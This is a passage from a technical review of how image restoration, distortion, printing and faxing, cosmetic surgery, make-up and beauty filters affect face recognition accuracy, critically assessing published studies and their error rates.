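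The second term is zero when the recognition network gives both pictures templates that point the same way, and λ sets how much that counts. The restored faces looked plausible and seemed to show the right people, at least on pictures that the researchers had shrunk themselves. These are the rank-one rates on TinyFace:

| What the recognition network received | Compact network | Larger network |
|---|---|---|
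| The small face, aligned and enlarged | 59.7% | 71.1% |
| The restored face | 44.0% | 52.2% |
| The restored face, after further joint training | not tested | 64.0% |

With the larger network, restoring the images increased the share of searches that ranked the wrong person first from 29% to 48%. Further training, combined with a second module that adapts the image for the recogniser, recovered much of the lost accuracy, but it never reached the level achieved with unrestored images.

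This is one restoration method from one laboratory, and it uses a fairly small network. Luevano and colleagues cite earlier work in which restoration improved recognition on poor pictures, so it doesn't always do harm. But Vasiljevic and colleagues similarly found that deblurring photographs of objects, even with exact knowledge of the blur, worked less well than training the recogniser on blurred pictures. Anyone who offers restoration as an aid to identification should have to show that it works better than using the untreated picture, and should show this on real camera images rather than just presenting attractive examples.

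The risk is even greater for human examiners, because a restored face hides the uncertainty that is visible in a blurred one. An investigator might restore a face, search a database with it and then compare the top candidate with the restored picture. The resemblance would be striking, because the search selected that candidate for its similarity to a face that includes details the software added. The investigator has to compare the candidate with the original picture instead, even if it shows very little.

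## Stretched, distorted and printed passport photographs

According to *On the Vulnerability of Face Recognition Systems*, passport applicants in many countries supply a printed photograph, which the passport office scans and sends to the production site. Any earlier change to the picture ends up in the passport's chip. D'Amato, Hall and McGarry (2010) reported that the US State Department had enrolled nearly 100 million face images of visa applicants. Some were scanned photographs of varying resolution, and others were submitted online.

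A passport's security features do not detect a photograph that the applicant altered before submitting it. The issuing country digitally signs the chip's data, and a gate checks the signature only to confirm that nobody has changed the data since. In its guidance on morphed photographs, NIST (2025) therefore says that the threat lies in systems that let people submit their own pictures, and that trusted capture reduces it significantly.

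Many alterations to passport photographs are innocent. Careless printing or an editing mistake can stretch a face, a cheap lens can distort it, and an applicant may alter the photograph to look younger.

### Three systems and 118 faces

A group at the University of Bologna measured how such changes affect recognition. In *On the Impact of Alterations on Face Photo Recognition Accuracy*, Ferrara, Franco and colleagues (2013) altered the enrolled image but not the probe, as would happen with a passport. *On the Effects of Image Alterations on Face Recognition Accuracy* (Ferrara, Franco and Maltoni, 2016) reports the experiment again and adds tests of morphs.

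The photographs came from the AR database, which contains 4,000 frontal pictures from two sessions two weeks apart. The researchers chose only well-lit pictures with neutral expressions. They enrolled 120 people from one session and used pictures of 134 people from the other as probes. Since 118 people appeared in both groups, there were 118 mated comparisons and 15,962 non-mated ones. They made the comparisons with two commercial products, VeriLook and Luxand, and a matcher based on SIFT, the local-feature method.

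The researchers applied three kinds of alteration:

- Barrel distortion, the outward bulge that a cheap lens produces, at six strengths from 10% to 20%.
- A change in the picture's height by 10% to 20%, either squeezing or stretching the face, with the width unchanged.
- A digital makeover with LiftMagic, a free web tool that imitates cosmetic surgery. It offers 16 local treatments, such as forehead injections and fuller lips, and one that combines them all. The researchers used the combined treatment at low, medium and high strength.

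They measured the false non-match rate (FNMR) at false match rates (FMR) of 1% and 0.1%:

| | VeriLook | Luxand | SIFT matcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal error rate, unaltered | 0.003% | 1.693% | 2.217% |
| Barrel distortion | No significant change | Slight, irregular changes | Slight, irregular changes |
| Squeezing or stretching | No significant change | Large rise in FNMR, about elevenfold at the strongest squeeze | Smaller rise |
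| Makeover | Marked rise at high strength | Rise, but the smallest of the three | Marked rise at high strength |

The non-mated comparisons were the same as in the unaltered test, so the thresholds did not change. The FNMR figures therefore apply to a gate whose operator does not know about the alteration. They do not measure whether stretching or retouching makes false matches more common. Ferrara and colleagues write that the FMR becomes significantly higher after a strong alteration, but they must mean the FNMR at a fixed FMR.

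### Why lens distortion did little and squeezing did a lot

Barrel distortion shrinks a picture more and more towards its edges. In a simple model, a point at distance r from the centre moves to

r′ = r (1 − p r²)

where r is 1 at the edge and p is the strength. With p = 0.20, a point at the edge moves inwards by 20%, a point halfway out by 5%, and a point a quarter of the way out by just over 1%. A face in the middle of the picture mostly changes in size, and alignment corrects for size. Ferrara and colleagues explain their result in the same way. A face that filled the frame or sat off-centre would suffer more.

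Squeezing changes the proportions of the face wherever it is in the picture, and uniform scaling cannot restore them. Suppose a system aligns faces by placing the eyes 60 pixels apart, and one person's mouth is normally 70 pixels below them. If the height of the picture is reduced by 20%, the mouth is only 56 pixels below the eyes, 14 pixels too high. Squeezing also changes the proportions more than stretching by the same percentage. Reducing the height by 20% has the same effect on the proportions as widening the face by 25%, whereas increasing the height by 20% has the same effect as narrowing the face by only 17%.

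The SIFT matcher was less sensitive because squeezing a face changes each small patch of it only a little. Ferrara and colleagues believe that systems based only on local features are fairly insensitive to a change in the shape of the whole face.

Luxand and VeriLook are closed products, so outsiders can't be certain why they differed. Luxand may have relied heavily on the layout of the face, and VeriLook more on local texture. The makeover results fit this explanation, since a makeover harmed Luxand least, and it changes the skin, eyelids and lips but leaves the eyes, nose and mouth roughly in place.

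### What 118 comparisons can show

With 118 mated comparisons, each rejection adds 0.85 percentage points to the FNMR, so the "slight, irregular" effects of lens distortion could come from one or two photographs crossing the threshold.

The elevenfold rise is much too large to be due to chance. Luxand's equal error rate of 1.693% corresponds to two rejections in 118. At the stricter threshold for an FMR of 0.1%, it must have rejected at least two of the unaltered pairs, so it rejected at least about 22 after the elevenfold rise. That is about 19%, compared with the 5% that Frontex accepts. McNemar's test gives a p-value below 0.0001 for 22 new rejections, even if the two pairs rejected originally were both accepted after alteration.

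VeriLook's good results are less certain than they look because the test was small. Its equal error rate of 0.003% is half of one false match in 15,962, which suggests that the researchers averaged one false match with no false rejections. But a system with a noticeable error rate could easily make no false rejections in 118 attempts. If the true rate is q, the chance of this is (1 − q)¹¹⁸, which falls to 5% only when q reaches about 2.5%. If squeezing raised VeriLook's true FNMR tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, a test of this size would still show no false rejections about three times in ten.

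The photographs were also easy to match because those in each pair were taken only two weeks apart, whereas a passport is often valid for ten years. A squeezed photograph would have less margin above the threshold after years of ageing. The 2016 chapter includes a harder test, with 526 mated comparisons from the AR and FERET collections, but it used no altered photographs. In that test, a newer version of VeriLook met the Frontex guideline, but Luxand's FNMR was well above 5%.

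Squeezing a photograph is an unreliable way to deceive a face recognition system. D'Amato and colleagues say that the State Department used face recognition to detect fraud in its visa lottery, where a person who entered twice would want the two photographs not to match. But if squeezing causes about a fifth of mated comparisons to fail, most squeezed photographs still match. A photograph that avoids detection may also fail to match later at the border.

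### Do newer systems still react to stretching?

No one seems to have published a test of a recent deep network on stretched passport photographs. The VeriLook version in the 2013 experiment was already old, and its results are weak evidence of how present-day software would perform.

Newer systems usually align faces using five points (the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth), which should help them with squeezed photographs. Shifting, rotating and uniformly scaling a squeezed face cannot bring all five points to their standard positions, so the software uses the closest fit. With the usual layout for ArcFace, a face squeezed by 20% comes out about 13% too wide and 10% too short. The eyes and the corners of the mouth are then about 3 pixels out of place in a picture of 112 × 112 pixels. If the software aligned only the eyes, the mouth would be 8 pixels too high.

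Networks also learn from photographs of people looking up, down or sideways. A head turned by 37 degrees appears roughly 20% narrower, so the training photographs already include changed proportions, although these normally come with other signs of a turned head.

*Analyzing the Impact of Shape & Context on the Face Recognition Performance* (2022) provides the closest evidence. It used 3D head models of different shapes to redraw the same face from new angles, then used a deep network to measure how similar the results were. Changing the head shape disturbed the person's identity more as the face turned away from the camera, because a profile shows more of the shape. This suggests that networks respond to face shape, but least in frontal images such as passport photographs. A moderate stretch probably lowers a modern system's scores without causing many rejections, at least when the probe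 is good.

Unlike blur, stretching destroys almost no information, and anyone who knows how much an image was stretched can reverse it. If the amount is unknown, a system could compare the probe with five versions of the enrolled image, each with different proportions, and keep the highest score. However, this would also give an impostor up to five chances to match, so the operator would have to raise the threshold.

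### How well do people cope with altered photographs?

Officials who check passport applications or rejected travellers may also have to judge altered photographs. Ferrara and colleagues used a questionnaire to test how well people do this. They showed pairs of photographs to 44 border guards and 543 other people, and asked whether each pair showed the same person or two very similar people. Some pairs were two ordinary photographs of one person, and the others were an ordinary photograph and a morph of that person with somebody else.

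More than half of the participants accepted most of the morphs as the same person, although they accepted the ordinary pairs more often. The border guards did no better than the others. Ferrara and colleagues find this surprising, but note that earlier research on passport officers reached the same conclusion.

This comparison is weaker evidence about professional experience than it appears. The researchers describe the larger group of 543 people as a general audience without special training, but about 439 of them were biometrics researchers, and the rest were students and professors. These people may well have known what a morph looks like. The result shows that border guards were no better than a group of mostly specialists, but not how they would compare with the general public.

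The question is also ambiguous. A morph made from someone's photograph partly shows that person, so "the same person" is a defensible answer. Nobody asked the participants whether a picture looked edited, though an official accepting a passport photograph needs to notice editing.

All the altered pictures in the questionnaire were morphs, so the results cannot show whether people notice that a face has been squeezed or given a digital makeover, or whether they can still recognise the person.

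### What printing, scanning and faxing do

A laser printer cannot vary the darkness of its toner smoothly, so it imitates shades with tiny dots, packed more densely in dark areas. A scanner then measures the page on a grid that does not line up with the dots. The scanned picture has softer edges, slightly different colours and a fine texture that was not in the original. *The Impact of Print-Scanning in Heterogeneous Morph Evaluation Scenarios* (2024) shows these changes by subtracting a digital photograph from its printed and scanned copy, which leaves noise and border effects.

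A scanned passport photograph usually has enough pixels for face recognition. A European passport photograph is 35 millimetres wide, which gives about 413 pixels at 300 dots per inch. In the standard passport layout, about 103 of those pixels lie between the eyes, more than the 96 that NIST recommended in 2011. A network such as ArcFace then shrinks the face to about a third of that size, which averages out most of the printer's dots. Printing and scanning should therefore do little harm to a modern system's performance, unless they also stretch the face or change its colours badly. They can do more harm to morph detection, because the fine detail they disturb may include traces of editing.

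Researchers who need printed and scanned passport photographs have to make them by hand. For *Printed and Scanned* (2026), researchers printed passport-style photographs on a laser printer, four to an A4 sheet, with a QR code beside each to identify the original. They scanned the sheets at 300 and 600 DPI and corrected any rotation, but did not sharpen the pictures or remove noise because that would have changed the effects they wanted to study.

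Fax machines do much more damage. In fine mode, a standard fax has 204 dots per inch across the page and 196 lines per inch down the page, and every dot is either black or white. At this resolution, the passport photograph is 281 dots wide. To imitate grey, the machine can treat each square of 4 × 4 dots as one unit, which allows 17 shades but leaves only about 70 units across the picture and about 18 between the eyes. The face has about as much resolution as in a NIST barcode image, with far fewer shades. The T.6 compression that some fax software uses is lossless, so the damage comes from reducing the picture to black and white.

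Photographs scanned from a finished document have further problems, which Clark, Whitelam and Bourlai describe in a chapter of *Face Recognition Across the Imaging Spectrum* (ed. Bourlai, 2016). Many passports have a security watermark printed across the face, and some photographs have a strong magenta cast. Lamination can degrade the image, and the holder may have aged or changed their hair. An officer faces these problems when there is no chip to read or when the chip's data may not be trustworthy.

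### Cleaning up a scanned photograph

Bourlai, Ross and Jain began studying such photographs in 2009, using passports from several countries. According to Clark, Whitelam and Bourlai, their program found the face with the Viola-Jones detector, adjusted the colours, aligned the eyes and evened out the brightness. It then removed noise and compared the face with a good photograph. This preparation improved recognition, although matching remained difficult.

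Bourlai, Ross and Jain (2011), in *Restoring Degraded Face Images*, extended the method to faxes. They tested three conditions: fax compression alone, fax compression followed by printing and scanning, and fax compression followed by actual fax transmission and scanning. Restoration improved both the pictures' appearance and matching accuracy.

Their noise removal uses a wavelet transform, as JPEG2000 does. Noise tends to produce many weak coefficients, while the edges of the face produce a few strong ones, so the program sets every coefficient x below a threshold T to zero. There are two common versions:

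Hard thresholding: x stays as it is if |x| > T, and otherwise becomes 0

Soft thresholding: |x| falls by T if |x| > T, and otherwise x becomes 0

With T = 10, both versions turn a coefficient of 4 into 0. A coefficient of 30 stays at 30 with the hard version and becomes 20 with the soft one. The result depends slightly on how the transform's grid falls on the picture, which can leave visible ripples. The program therefore repeats the process on shifted copies, moves them back and averages them.

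This method leaves traces of watermarks, because their lines can be as strong as the features of the face. In later work, including Bourlai, Clark and Best-Rowden (2013), *Methodological insights on restoring face photos of multinational passports*, the West Virginia University group looked for better ways to restore passport photographs. One was inpainting, which treats the watermark as damage and fills it in from its surroundings. A person first marks the affected area. The program then looks for the picture u that minimises

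total variation of u + Σ λ (β − α)²

The total variation is the sum of the changes in brightness between neighbouring pixels. In the second term, α is a wavelet coefficient of the scanned picture and β is the corresponding one in the restored picture, so this term keeps the two pictures similar. In the marked area λ is zero, so the program can use the smoothest filling. A single edge from brightness 50 to 150 adds 100 to the total variation however sharp it is, whereas noise adds to it with every rise and fall. Minimising the total therefore removes noise while keeping edges. Another method copies similar patches from elsewhere in the picture. With either method, the skin filled in under the watermark is a guess, and a mole hidden by a line would disappear.

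In *Enhancing passport images for face recognition*, published by the optics society SPIE, Clark and Bourlai tested face matchers on scanned passport photographs. After inpainting and noise removal, a matcher based on local binary patterns ranked the right person first in 46.2% of searches and among the first five in 81%. This was the most promising treatment for their two academic matchers. But a commercial matcher, G8, ranked the right person first in about 81% of searches with the untreated scans and did worse after restoration.

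They suggest that G8 has its own restoration step, which the extra processing disturbed. That is plausible, and it would mean that restoring a picture beforehand helps only matchers that lack such a step. The later test on tiny faces also found that a good network did better without restoration. The West Virginia collections were small, with 130 people in the one that Clark, Whitelam and Bourlai used, so moderate differences between methods could be due to chance. Still, the commercial matcher did much better on raw scans than the academic one did on restored pictures, so an agency with both would have gained more from using the better matcher than from restoring its photographs.

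## Surgery, cosmetics and simulated changes to facial features

Plastic surgery changes the face itself, so its effects, unlike those of a poor scan, can't be corrected with a better image. In 2010, surgery looked like a serious obstacle to face recognition, because the best of six algorithms identified only 54% of patients when comparing photographs from before and after their operations. Ten years later, two deep-learning systems identified more than 99% of the people in the same collection. Better algorithms explain most of the improvement, but the early tests had probably also exaggerated the effect of surgery by comparing photographs that differed in many other ways.

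### Nine hundred patients

Singh, Vatsa and Noore (2009) first studied about 500 patients in *Effect of Plastic Surgery on Face Recognition*. The following year, they and three others published a larger study with 1,800 photographs of 900 people, each photographed once before surgery and once after. Most of the pictures came from two websites about cosmetic surgery.

*Deceiving faces*, a survey by Nappi, Ricciardi and Tistarelli (2016), counts 308 facelifts, 192 nose operations, 105 eyelid operations, 74 ear operations, 73 skin peels, 60 brow lifts, 32 dermabrasions (which sand away the outer skin) and 56 other procedures. This mix is much more drastic than what the public undergoes. By the survey's figures, facelifts make up about 1% of cosmetic procedures on the face, and botulinum toxin injections make up more than half.

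In each of ten trials, Singh's team trained the algorithms on 360 people and tested them on the other 540. *A Sparse Representation Approach to Face Matching across Plastic Surgery* (Aggarwal, Biswas and colleagues, 2012) lists rank-one rates ranging from 29.1% for PCA to 54.2% for a neural network that used Gabor filters, which respond to stripes of a particular width and direction. LDA, local feature analysis, local binary patterns and SURF (a faster relative of SIFT) fell in between. On photographs of 900 people who had not had surgery, PCA scored 59.3% and the neural network 84.1%. Singh's team attributed the drop of about 30 percentage points to surgery.

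### What else had changed

Erdogmus, Kose and Dugelay (2012) pointed out in *Impact Analysis of Nose Alterations on 2D and 3D Face Recognition* that the two tests used different people from different collections. Some collections are harder than others, so the drop could not measure the effect of surgery alone. Singh's team had only one photograph of each patient from before surgery, so they could not test how well the algorithms recognised the same people without surgery.

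The photographs in each pair also differed in expression, make-up and facial hair. Aggarwal and colleagues noticed differences in camera and imaging conditions. Jillela and Ross found duplicates and variations in pose and in the distance between the eyes, a criticism that Rathgeb, Dogan and colleagues (2020) repeat in *Plastic Surgery*. The patients also had to heal before the second photograph, so they were at least slightly older in it.

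The ear operations offer a rough way to separate the effects of surgery from those of faulty photographs. They hardly change the part of the face that most algorithms compare, but the photographs came from the same websites as the others and presumably had the same faults. Nappi and colleagues compared eight algorithms by procedure, and seven recognised ear patients most accurately. Surgery itself therefore probably reduced accuracy somewhat, unless the ear patients happened to have better photographs.

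### Comparing the face in parts

Most operations leave part of the face unchanged, so several later methods compared its parts separately. Aggarwal and colleagues cropped the eyes, eyebrows, nose and mouth from each picture. Their method needed several examples of each part for every enrolled person, but they had only one photograph of each. To get more examples, they took the most similar-looking parts from another collection and labelled them as that person's.

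The program then described each part of the probe, y, as a mixture of the stored parts, the columns of a matrix A. It looked for the weights x that

minimise Σ|xⱼ| subject to Ax = y

which favours mixtures of only a few stored parts. For each enrolled person i, it rebuilt the probe's part using only the weights xᵢ on that person's examples and measured the error |y − Axᵢ|. The person with the smallest total error over the six parts was the match.

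This method reached 77.9% on the surgery photographs. The best single part was the nose, at 40.9%, even though about a fifth of the patients had had their noses reshaped. Ordinary PCA scored 46.4% with the six parts combined and 29.1% on the whole face, so dividing the face into parts helped even without the search for sparse mixtures.

However, commercial software did even better without any such design. *Periocular biometrics* (2023) reports that Jillela and Ross reached 85.3% in 2012 using the whole-face matchers VeriLook and PittPatt, and 87.4% when they also compared the eye region separately. Much of the alarming 2010 result was therefore due to the choice of algorithms.

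These methods were not yet suitable for a border gate, despite their high rank-one rates. Rathgeb and colleagues list a 2015 method that ranked the right person first in 95.3% of searches but had an equal error rate of 10.8%. The right person's score can be the highest in a search and still fall below the threshold for accepting a match.

### Replacing only the nose

Erdogmus and colleagues avoided the problem of mismatched photographs by simulating changes to the nose instead of studying surgery patients. They used FRGC v1.0, a collection of photographs and three-dimensional scans. For each of 943 scans of 275 people, a program chose another person at random, aligned the two faces, and bent the first nose into the shape of the second. It did this with a thin-plate spline, a formula that imitates how a thin metal sheet bends when pushed through fixed points. For the 2D test, they laid the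 original photograph over the new shape, which worked for 904 images of 268 people.

The altered faces looked realistic. In an online survey, people told them from the originals only about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The researchers then compared unaltered faces with each other, and afterwards with the altered versions. These are the percentages of mated comparisons that each method accepted at a false match rate (FMR) of 0.1%:

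| Method | Data | Own nose | Another's nose | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 2D | 27.5 | 21.2 | 23% |
| LDA | 2D | 50.7 | 40.1 | 21% |
| Local binary patterns | 2D | 81.5 | 71.7 | 12% |
| PCA | 3D | 49.9 | 35.2 | 29% |
| LDA | 3D | 56.7 | 42.2 | 26% |
| Volume difference | 3D | 57.0 | 35.2 | 38% |
| Warping parameters | 3D | 81.2 | 60.8 | 25% |

The fairest comparison of 2D and 3D recognition is between local binary patterns, a 2D method, and warping parameters, a 3D method that records how a standard face must bend to fit the scan. They were almost equally accurate on unaltered faces, but the new nose reduced the 3D method's accuracy by 20 percentage points and the 2D method's by 10. 3D scans are useful because they measure shape directly, but this also makes them sensitive to changes in shape, whereas a nose that sticks out further changes few pixels in an image taken from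 the front.

The simulated surgery was also easier for the 2D methods to handle than real surgery would be, because the original photograph still showed the shadows and highlights of the old nose. The 3D volume and warping methods align each scan by the outer corners of the eyes and the tip of the nose, so a new nose can shift the whole face. The volume method, which has no further alignment step, lost the most performance.

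Erdogmus and colleagues did not report whether an altered face matched the person whose nose it had received. They planned a later study of nose alterations as a means of deception, so this experiment covers only false rejections.

### Simulated noses and real ones

Singh's team had reported separate results for nose surgery, which allows a direct comparison. These are rank-one rates in per cent:

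| Method | Own nose | Simulated nose | Simulated nose, training on another collection | Real nose surgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 40.2 | 30.0 | 24.7 | 23.1 |
| LDA | 64.7 | 51.6 | 27.9 | 24.1 |
| Local binary patterns | 91.9 | 86.5 | 86.5 | 44.8 |

The close agreement between the last two columns for PCA and LDA is weak evidence that the simulation was accurate, though Erdogmus and colleagues took it as a sign that it was. LDA lost 13 points when the noses were altered and another 24 when the training data changed. The researchers did not test unaltered faces with the new training data, so it is unclear how much of the final figure is due to the altered noses.

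Local binary patterns, which need no training, give a clearer result. Changing only the nose in simulation lowered their recognition rate by about 5 points. With real nose surgery, the method recognised barely half as many people as with simulated surgery. Singh's gallery was about three times as large, and a surgeon may change more than the simulation did, but differences in camera, lighting and expression probably account for much of the gap. The 2010 study alone would have given readers little reason to suspect that the nose itself mattered so little to this method.

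### Make-up, real and painted on

Make-up is easier to study than surgery because researchers can photograph the same person repeatedly with and without it. Dantcheva, Chen and Ross studied its effect in 2012 and summarised the work in *Makeup challenges automated face recognition systems* (SPIE Newsroom, 2013). They took four images of each of 99 women from YouTube make-up tutorials, two before the make-up was applied and two after. They tested VeriLook and three research methods, one based on Gabor filters, one on local binary patterns and one on both.

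*Impact and Detection of Facial Beautification in Face Recognition* (Rathgeb, Dantcheva and Busch, 2019) reports that the combined method had an equal error rate of 3.78% when neither face had make-up and 15.89% when only one did. Error rates were also much lower when both faces had make-up than when only one did. Make-up therefore caused the most trouble when it changed between photographs, and wearing the same make-up at the gate as in a passport photograph should have little effect on accuracy. Eye make-up had the strongest effect.

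The two photographs without makeup gave this study a baseline that the surgery collection lacked. However, they were probably easy to match, because two frames from the start of a video are likely to share lighting and expression. WVU's *Makeup Dataset* page also warns that a few women changed their hairstyle drastically between the before and after pictures.

In a more controlled test, the researchers used an online tool to add lipstick, eye make-up or a full makeover to photographs of 51 other women. The combined method's equal error rates were between 2.90% and 5.44%, compared with about 16% for real make-up. The digital make-up left hair, pose and lighting unchanged. However, the difference in error rates does not measure the effect of these factors alone, because the women were different and the digital make-up may have been lighter than what people wear in tutorials. The Bologna group's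 digital makeover had already shown that the strength of a simulation matters a good deal.

### Which alarms have lapsed

Rathgeb and colleagues repeated the surgery test in 2020 with ArcFace and Cognitec's commercial system, FaceVACS. On Singh's photographs, FaceVACS ranked the right person first in 99.16% of searches and ArcFace in 99.51%. The researchers also collected before-and-after pictures of 638 people, mostly of passport quality. At a false match rate of 0.1%, FaceVACS rejected none of these people and ArcFace rejected two, both after eyebrow surgery.

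The new surgery pairs still scored lower with ArcFace, averaging 0.580 against 0.726 for ordinary mated pairs, though both averages were above the threshold of 0.36. If the scores were normally distributed with the reported spread, a stricter threshold of 0.45 would reject about 6% of the surgery pairs and almost none of the ordinary ones. The difference cannot all be attributed to surgery, because the comparison group again consisted of other people from research collections, and 60% of them were men, whereas 85% of the patients were women.

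Both systems had most difficulty with surgery on the facial bones, which was often part of an operation to make a face more feminine. One such patient's score was close to those of strangers. Hormone treatment can also change a face. *Periocular biometrics* cites a study of gender transition in which face matchers began to fail after only a few months of treatment. Such changes are rare, so they hardly affect an overall error rate, but every gate may reject an affected traveller until she gets a new passport.

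*Improving Makeup Face Verification by Exploring Part-Based Representations* (Angeloni and Pedrini, 2021) tested 13 deep networks on the YouTube collection, which had grown to 151 women. The best network had an equal error rate of 1.48% when comparing bare faces with made-up ones, lower than the 2012 method's rate for pairs of bare faces. On three other collections of web photographs, the best networks had rates of 2.0%, 4.2% and 5.8%. Those collections have no pairs of bare faces for comparison, so the errors could come from pose or picture quality as easily as from make-up.

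The choice of threshold also affected the error rates. With a threshold set on the YouTube pictures, the average of the two error rates on one of the harder collections was 7.68%, compared with 4.22% for a system tuned to that collection.

*OODFace* (2024) tested recent networks on simulated make-up and found only a small loss of accuracy. At the fifth level of strength, AdaFace's accuracy fell from 95.45% to 94.99% and ArcFace's from 92.61% to 91.25%. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) describes a photo session in which even random face paint had little effect on current networks.

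Ordinary make-up and most cosmetic surgery are thus no longer serious obstacles to a good system with good photographs. Both still have some effect, and make-up affects mainly women. In *Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy*, Albiero, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found that make-up still lowered the similarity scores between photographs of the same woman. When they balanced the photographs for make-up and for how much of the face was visible, women's false non-match rates fell below men's. Impersonation also remains a concern, since skilled make-up artists can imitate another person's face, as Rathgeb and colleagues note in the 2019 survey.

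### Small effects that add up

Simulation can show that a particular change causes errors, because everything else stays the same. It can also understate a problem if the change causes errors only in combination with others. *Investigation into the Reliability of Facial Recognition Systems* tested make-up and facial expression separately and together, and only the combination had a statistically significant effect. Each small drop in the match score reduces the margin above the threshold, so several drops together can cause an error.

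Real photographs include such combinations, so they better indicate how many people a system will reject. But they cannot show whether the operator should improve the lighting, buy better software or ask people to remove their make-up. For surgery, researchers could answer both kinds of question in one study by photographing patients twice before the operation and once after it, and simulating the operation on one of the earlier pictures. The two earlier pictures would give a baseline for the same people, the simulation would show the effect of the changed feature, and the later photograph would add the effects of healing, ageing and a different day.

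## Retouching and beauty filters

A phone app can enlarge the eyes, narrow the nose and smooth the skin in a photograph within seconds. Current face recognition networks usually still recognise the person, and fail mainly when a filter distorts the shape of the face or covers most of it. In a 2025 test of 32 Instagram filters, a good network rejected about a fifth of comparisons between two photographs of the same person with the five most harmful filters. If both photographs have the same filter, the risk is instead a false match, because the filter makes different people look more alike to the software.

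### What the tools change

Srock, Tapia and Busch (2025), in *Detection of Digital Facial Retouching utilizing Face Beauty Information*, list the changes that six popular apps make to faces. Meitu, for example, removes wrinkles and spots and lightens the face and eyes. FotoRus enlarges the eyes, slims the face and nose, and reduces dark rings under the eyes. InstaBeauty also enhances the smile. Most apps combine several operations, which disturb different steps of face recognition.

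Skin smoothing is a selective low-pass filter that averages away pores and wrinkles but leaves the edges of the eyes and lips sharp. It affects template extraction, and should harm methods based on fine texture, such as local binary patterns, more than deep networks, which lose most of that texture when the face is shrunk to about 112 pixels across. Colour changes also affect this step, but deep networks tolerate them well unless parts of the face turn pure white or black.

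Reshaping can also disturb alignment. Lifting the corners of the mouth or shortening the nose moves some of the five landmarks that most systems use, and alignment then shifts or scales the whole face to compensate. Enlarging the eyes leaves their centres in place, and narrowing the jaw moves none of the landmarks, so the face is still aligned correctly but its proportions are wrong.

Overlays such as sunglasses or a dog's nose interfere at an earlier stage of recognition, because the detector may not find the face. If it does, the software has to estimate the positions of the hidden landmarks, and the overlay's pixels then contribute to the template.

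### Retouched portraits

Bharati, Singh and colleagues (2016), in *Detecting Facial Retouching Using Supervised Deep Learning*, tested the desktop program PortraitPro Studio Max. Jain, Singh and Vatsa (2019), in *On Detecting GANs and Retouching based Synthetic Alterations*, describe the collection, which has 2,600 original and 2,275 retouched photographs of 211 men and 114 women. Each person appears once in each of seven retouched sets. The first two sets have small, local changes, and the seventh differs most from the originals.

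According to the 2019 survey by Rathgeb and colleagues, a commercial system ranked the right person first in every search with the original photographs and in an average of 97.67% of searches with the retouched ones. Identity Week's *face recognition algorithm uncovers photoshopped images* reports a drop of up to 25%, which presumably comes from the heaviest retouching or from OpenBR, the open-source matcher in the study.

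Rathgeb and colleagues object that some of the retouched faces look like dolls. The worst results are therefore a poor guide to portraits that someone would submit for a passport. The strength of the alteration mattered as much in the Bologna makeover test, where one commercial matcher's equal error rate was about 2% for the mildest makeover and 17% for the strongest, according to the survey.

The 2016 study also trained a network to tell retouched photographs from originals. It correctly classified 87.1% of the main collection and 96.2% of a second collection, which contained photographs of 165 celebrities. An older method designed for magazine pictures scored 48.8% on the main collection, no better than guessing. But the new detector was also almost perfect at detecting make-up in unretouched photographs. Rathgeb and colleagues conclude that it responded to an exaggerated appearance and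 might miss retouching that looks natural. It might also wrongly flag an unretouched photograph of an applicant who wears a lot of make-up.

### Can a detector recognise an unfamiliar tool?

Jain and Vatsa's group raised the detection rate on the same collection to 99.65% by classifying small patches of each picture. When they trained the network only on the heaviest retouching, it still classified over 99% of the other pictures correctly. However, the same program had produced all of them, so the network may have learned to recognize traces of that program.

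Jain and colleagues also wanted to check that the network was not detecting repeated JPEG compression. They converted the pictures to PNG, retrained the network and got similar results. This check is weak because PNG is lossless and preserves any JPEG artifacts already in the pixels.

*Demography-based Facial Retouching Detection using Subclass Supervised Sparse Autoencoder* (Bharati, Vatsa and colleagues, 2017) used two retouching tools and photographs of 600 Indian, Chinese and Caucasian people. The 2016 detector was right 84–85% of the time when its training and test photographs came from the same ethnic group, and 76–81% when they came from different groups. A new method that used the groups in training reached 94–98% and 92–94% in the same two conditions. Both detectors did worse on women, possibly because some of the women already wore make-up in the original photographs. Both tools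 were in the training data, so this study did not test the detectors on unfamiliar software either.

Srock and colleagues did run such a test. They trained a network on photographs from five of the six apps, tested it on the sixth, and repeated this for every app. The training and test photographs also came from different collections. These are the average equal error rates:

| What the detector used | Error on the unfamiliar app |
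|---|---|
| The whole photograph | 29.9% |
| The cropped face | 12.9% |
| Wave patterns in the cropped face (DCT) | 2.7% |
| Noise in the cropped face | 2.2% |
| All three for the cropped face, plus beauty scores | 1.1% |

The noise features describe the small irregularities left after the picture's visible content is filtered out. Retouching disturbs these irregularities even where the skin looks natural. The beauty scores come from two networks that imitate human ratings. For every app, both networks gave the retouched faces higher average scores than the originals.

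These results are encouraging, but the 1.1% error rate is too optimistic because Srock and colleagues chose the weights for the combination by minimising the error on the test photographs. The 2.2% for noise is also the best result from six training settings, one of which gave 12%. A passport office facing a new app could not choose its settings this way. Srock and colleagues also report that a 2020 method from Rathgeb's group had an error rate of about 2% for known tools and just under 10% for unknown ones. That method had the advantage of comparing the suspect photograph with an unretouched one of the same person, as *Label-guided Facial Retouching Reversion* (2024) explains.

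Even a good detector raises many false alarms if few people retouch. Suppose 200 of 10,000 applicants submit retouched photographs, and the detector misses 2.2% of these and wrongly flags 2.2% of the untouched ones. It flags about 196 of the 200, but also about 216 untouched photographs.

An office would also want to know what had been changed, since narrowing a jaw matters more than removing a pimple. Most detectors only classify a photograph as retouched or not. *RetouchingFFHQ* (2023) provides training photographs labelled with the kind and degree of retouching. Retouching can also hide other manipulations. In *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?* (2026), heavily brightening the face raised the share of fakes that a detector missed from 21.7% to 35.0%.

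### Three studies of phone filters

Hedman, Skepetzis and colleagues (2021), in *On the Effect of Selfie Beautification Filters on Face Detection and Recognition*, imitated nine popular Instagram filters that change colour, contrast or lighting. They also pasted a dog's nose, clear glasses or sunglasses onto faces. For each of 158 celebrities, they enrolled one unfiltered web photograph and used filtered ones as probes. These are the results for two of their three networks, ResNet-34 and the deeper ResNet-50:

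| Filter | Faces detected | Equal error rate, ResNet-34 | Equal error rate, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| Colour and lighting | 98.9% | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| Dog's nose | 97.8% | 7.3% | 1.6% |
| Clear glasses | 84.8% | 8.2% | 2.8% |
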